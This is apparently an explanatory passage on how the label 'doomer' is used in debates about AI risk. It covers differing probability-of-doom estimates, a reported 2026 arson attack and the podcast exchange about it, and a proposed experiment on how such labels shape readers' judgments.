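MIT Technology Review acknowledged that many of the people it called doomers would rather be called advocates for AI safety. Others use the word cheerfully, including Shapira, whose podcast is called *Doom Debates*. The label covers a wide range of opinion. Axios lists the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of the probability of doom as 99.99 percent and Dario Amodei's as 10 to 25 percent, and people have called both of them doomers.

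Sacks's remark shows how this can distort an argument. By saying that "doomer narratives" were wrong, he could count a failed expectation of imminent AGI against everyone who worries about AI, including people who had never predicted a date. The word "optimist" can mislead in the same way, because it covers both people who think alignment is easy and people who think superintelligence is impossible.

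Some of the labels are much harsher. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. The attacker had joined PauseAI's online chat and posted about 30 messages. In *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, Shapira discussed the attack with Steven Balik, an investor who had called Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist". Balik defended the word by citing Yudkowsky's mention of airstrikes in TIME. When Shapira objected that they were escalating, Balik said it was all nonsense anyway. A month later, the journalist Robert Wright accused the AI industry's lobby of smearing Bernie Sanders and two critics of AI companies as stooges of China.

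Nobody seems to have measured how these labels affect readers. Hoes and Gilardi varied what the headlines said about AI but not how the headlines labeled the people giving the warnings. In a similar experiment, researchers could show everyone the same warning but describe its author as a "doomer" to some and an "AI safety researcher" to others, then ask how credible the warning was and what the author had claimed. The second question may matter more, because a reader who sees "doomer" might remember a 10 percent estimate as a prediction that everyone will die.
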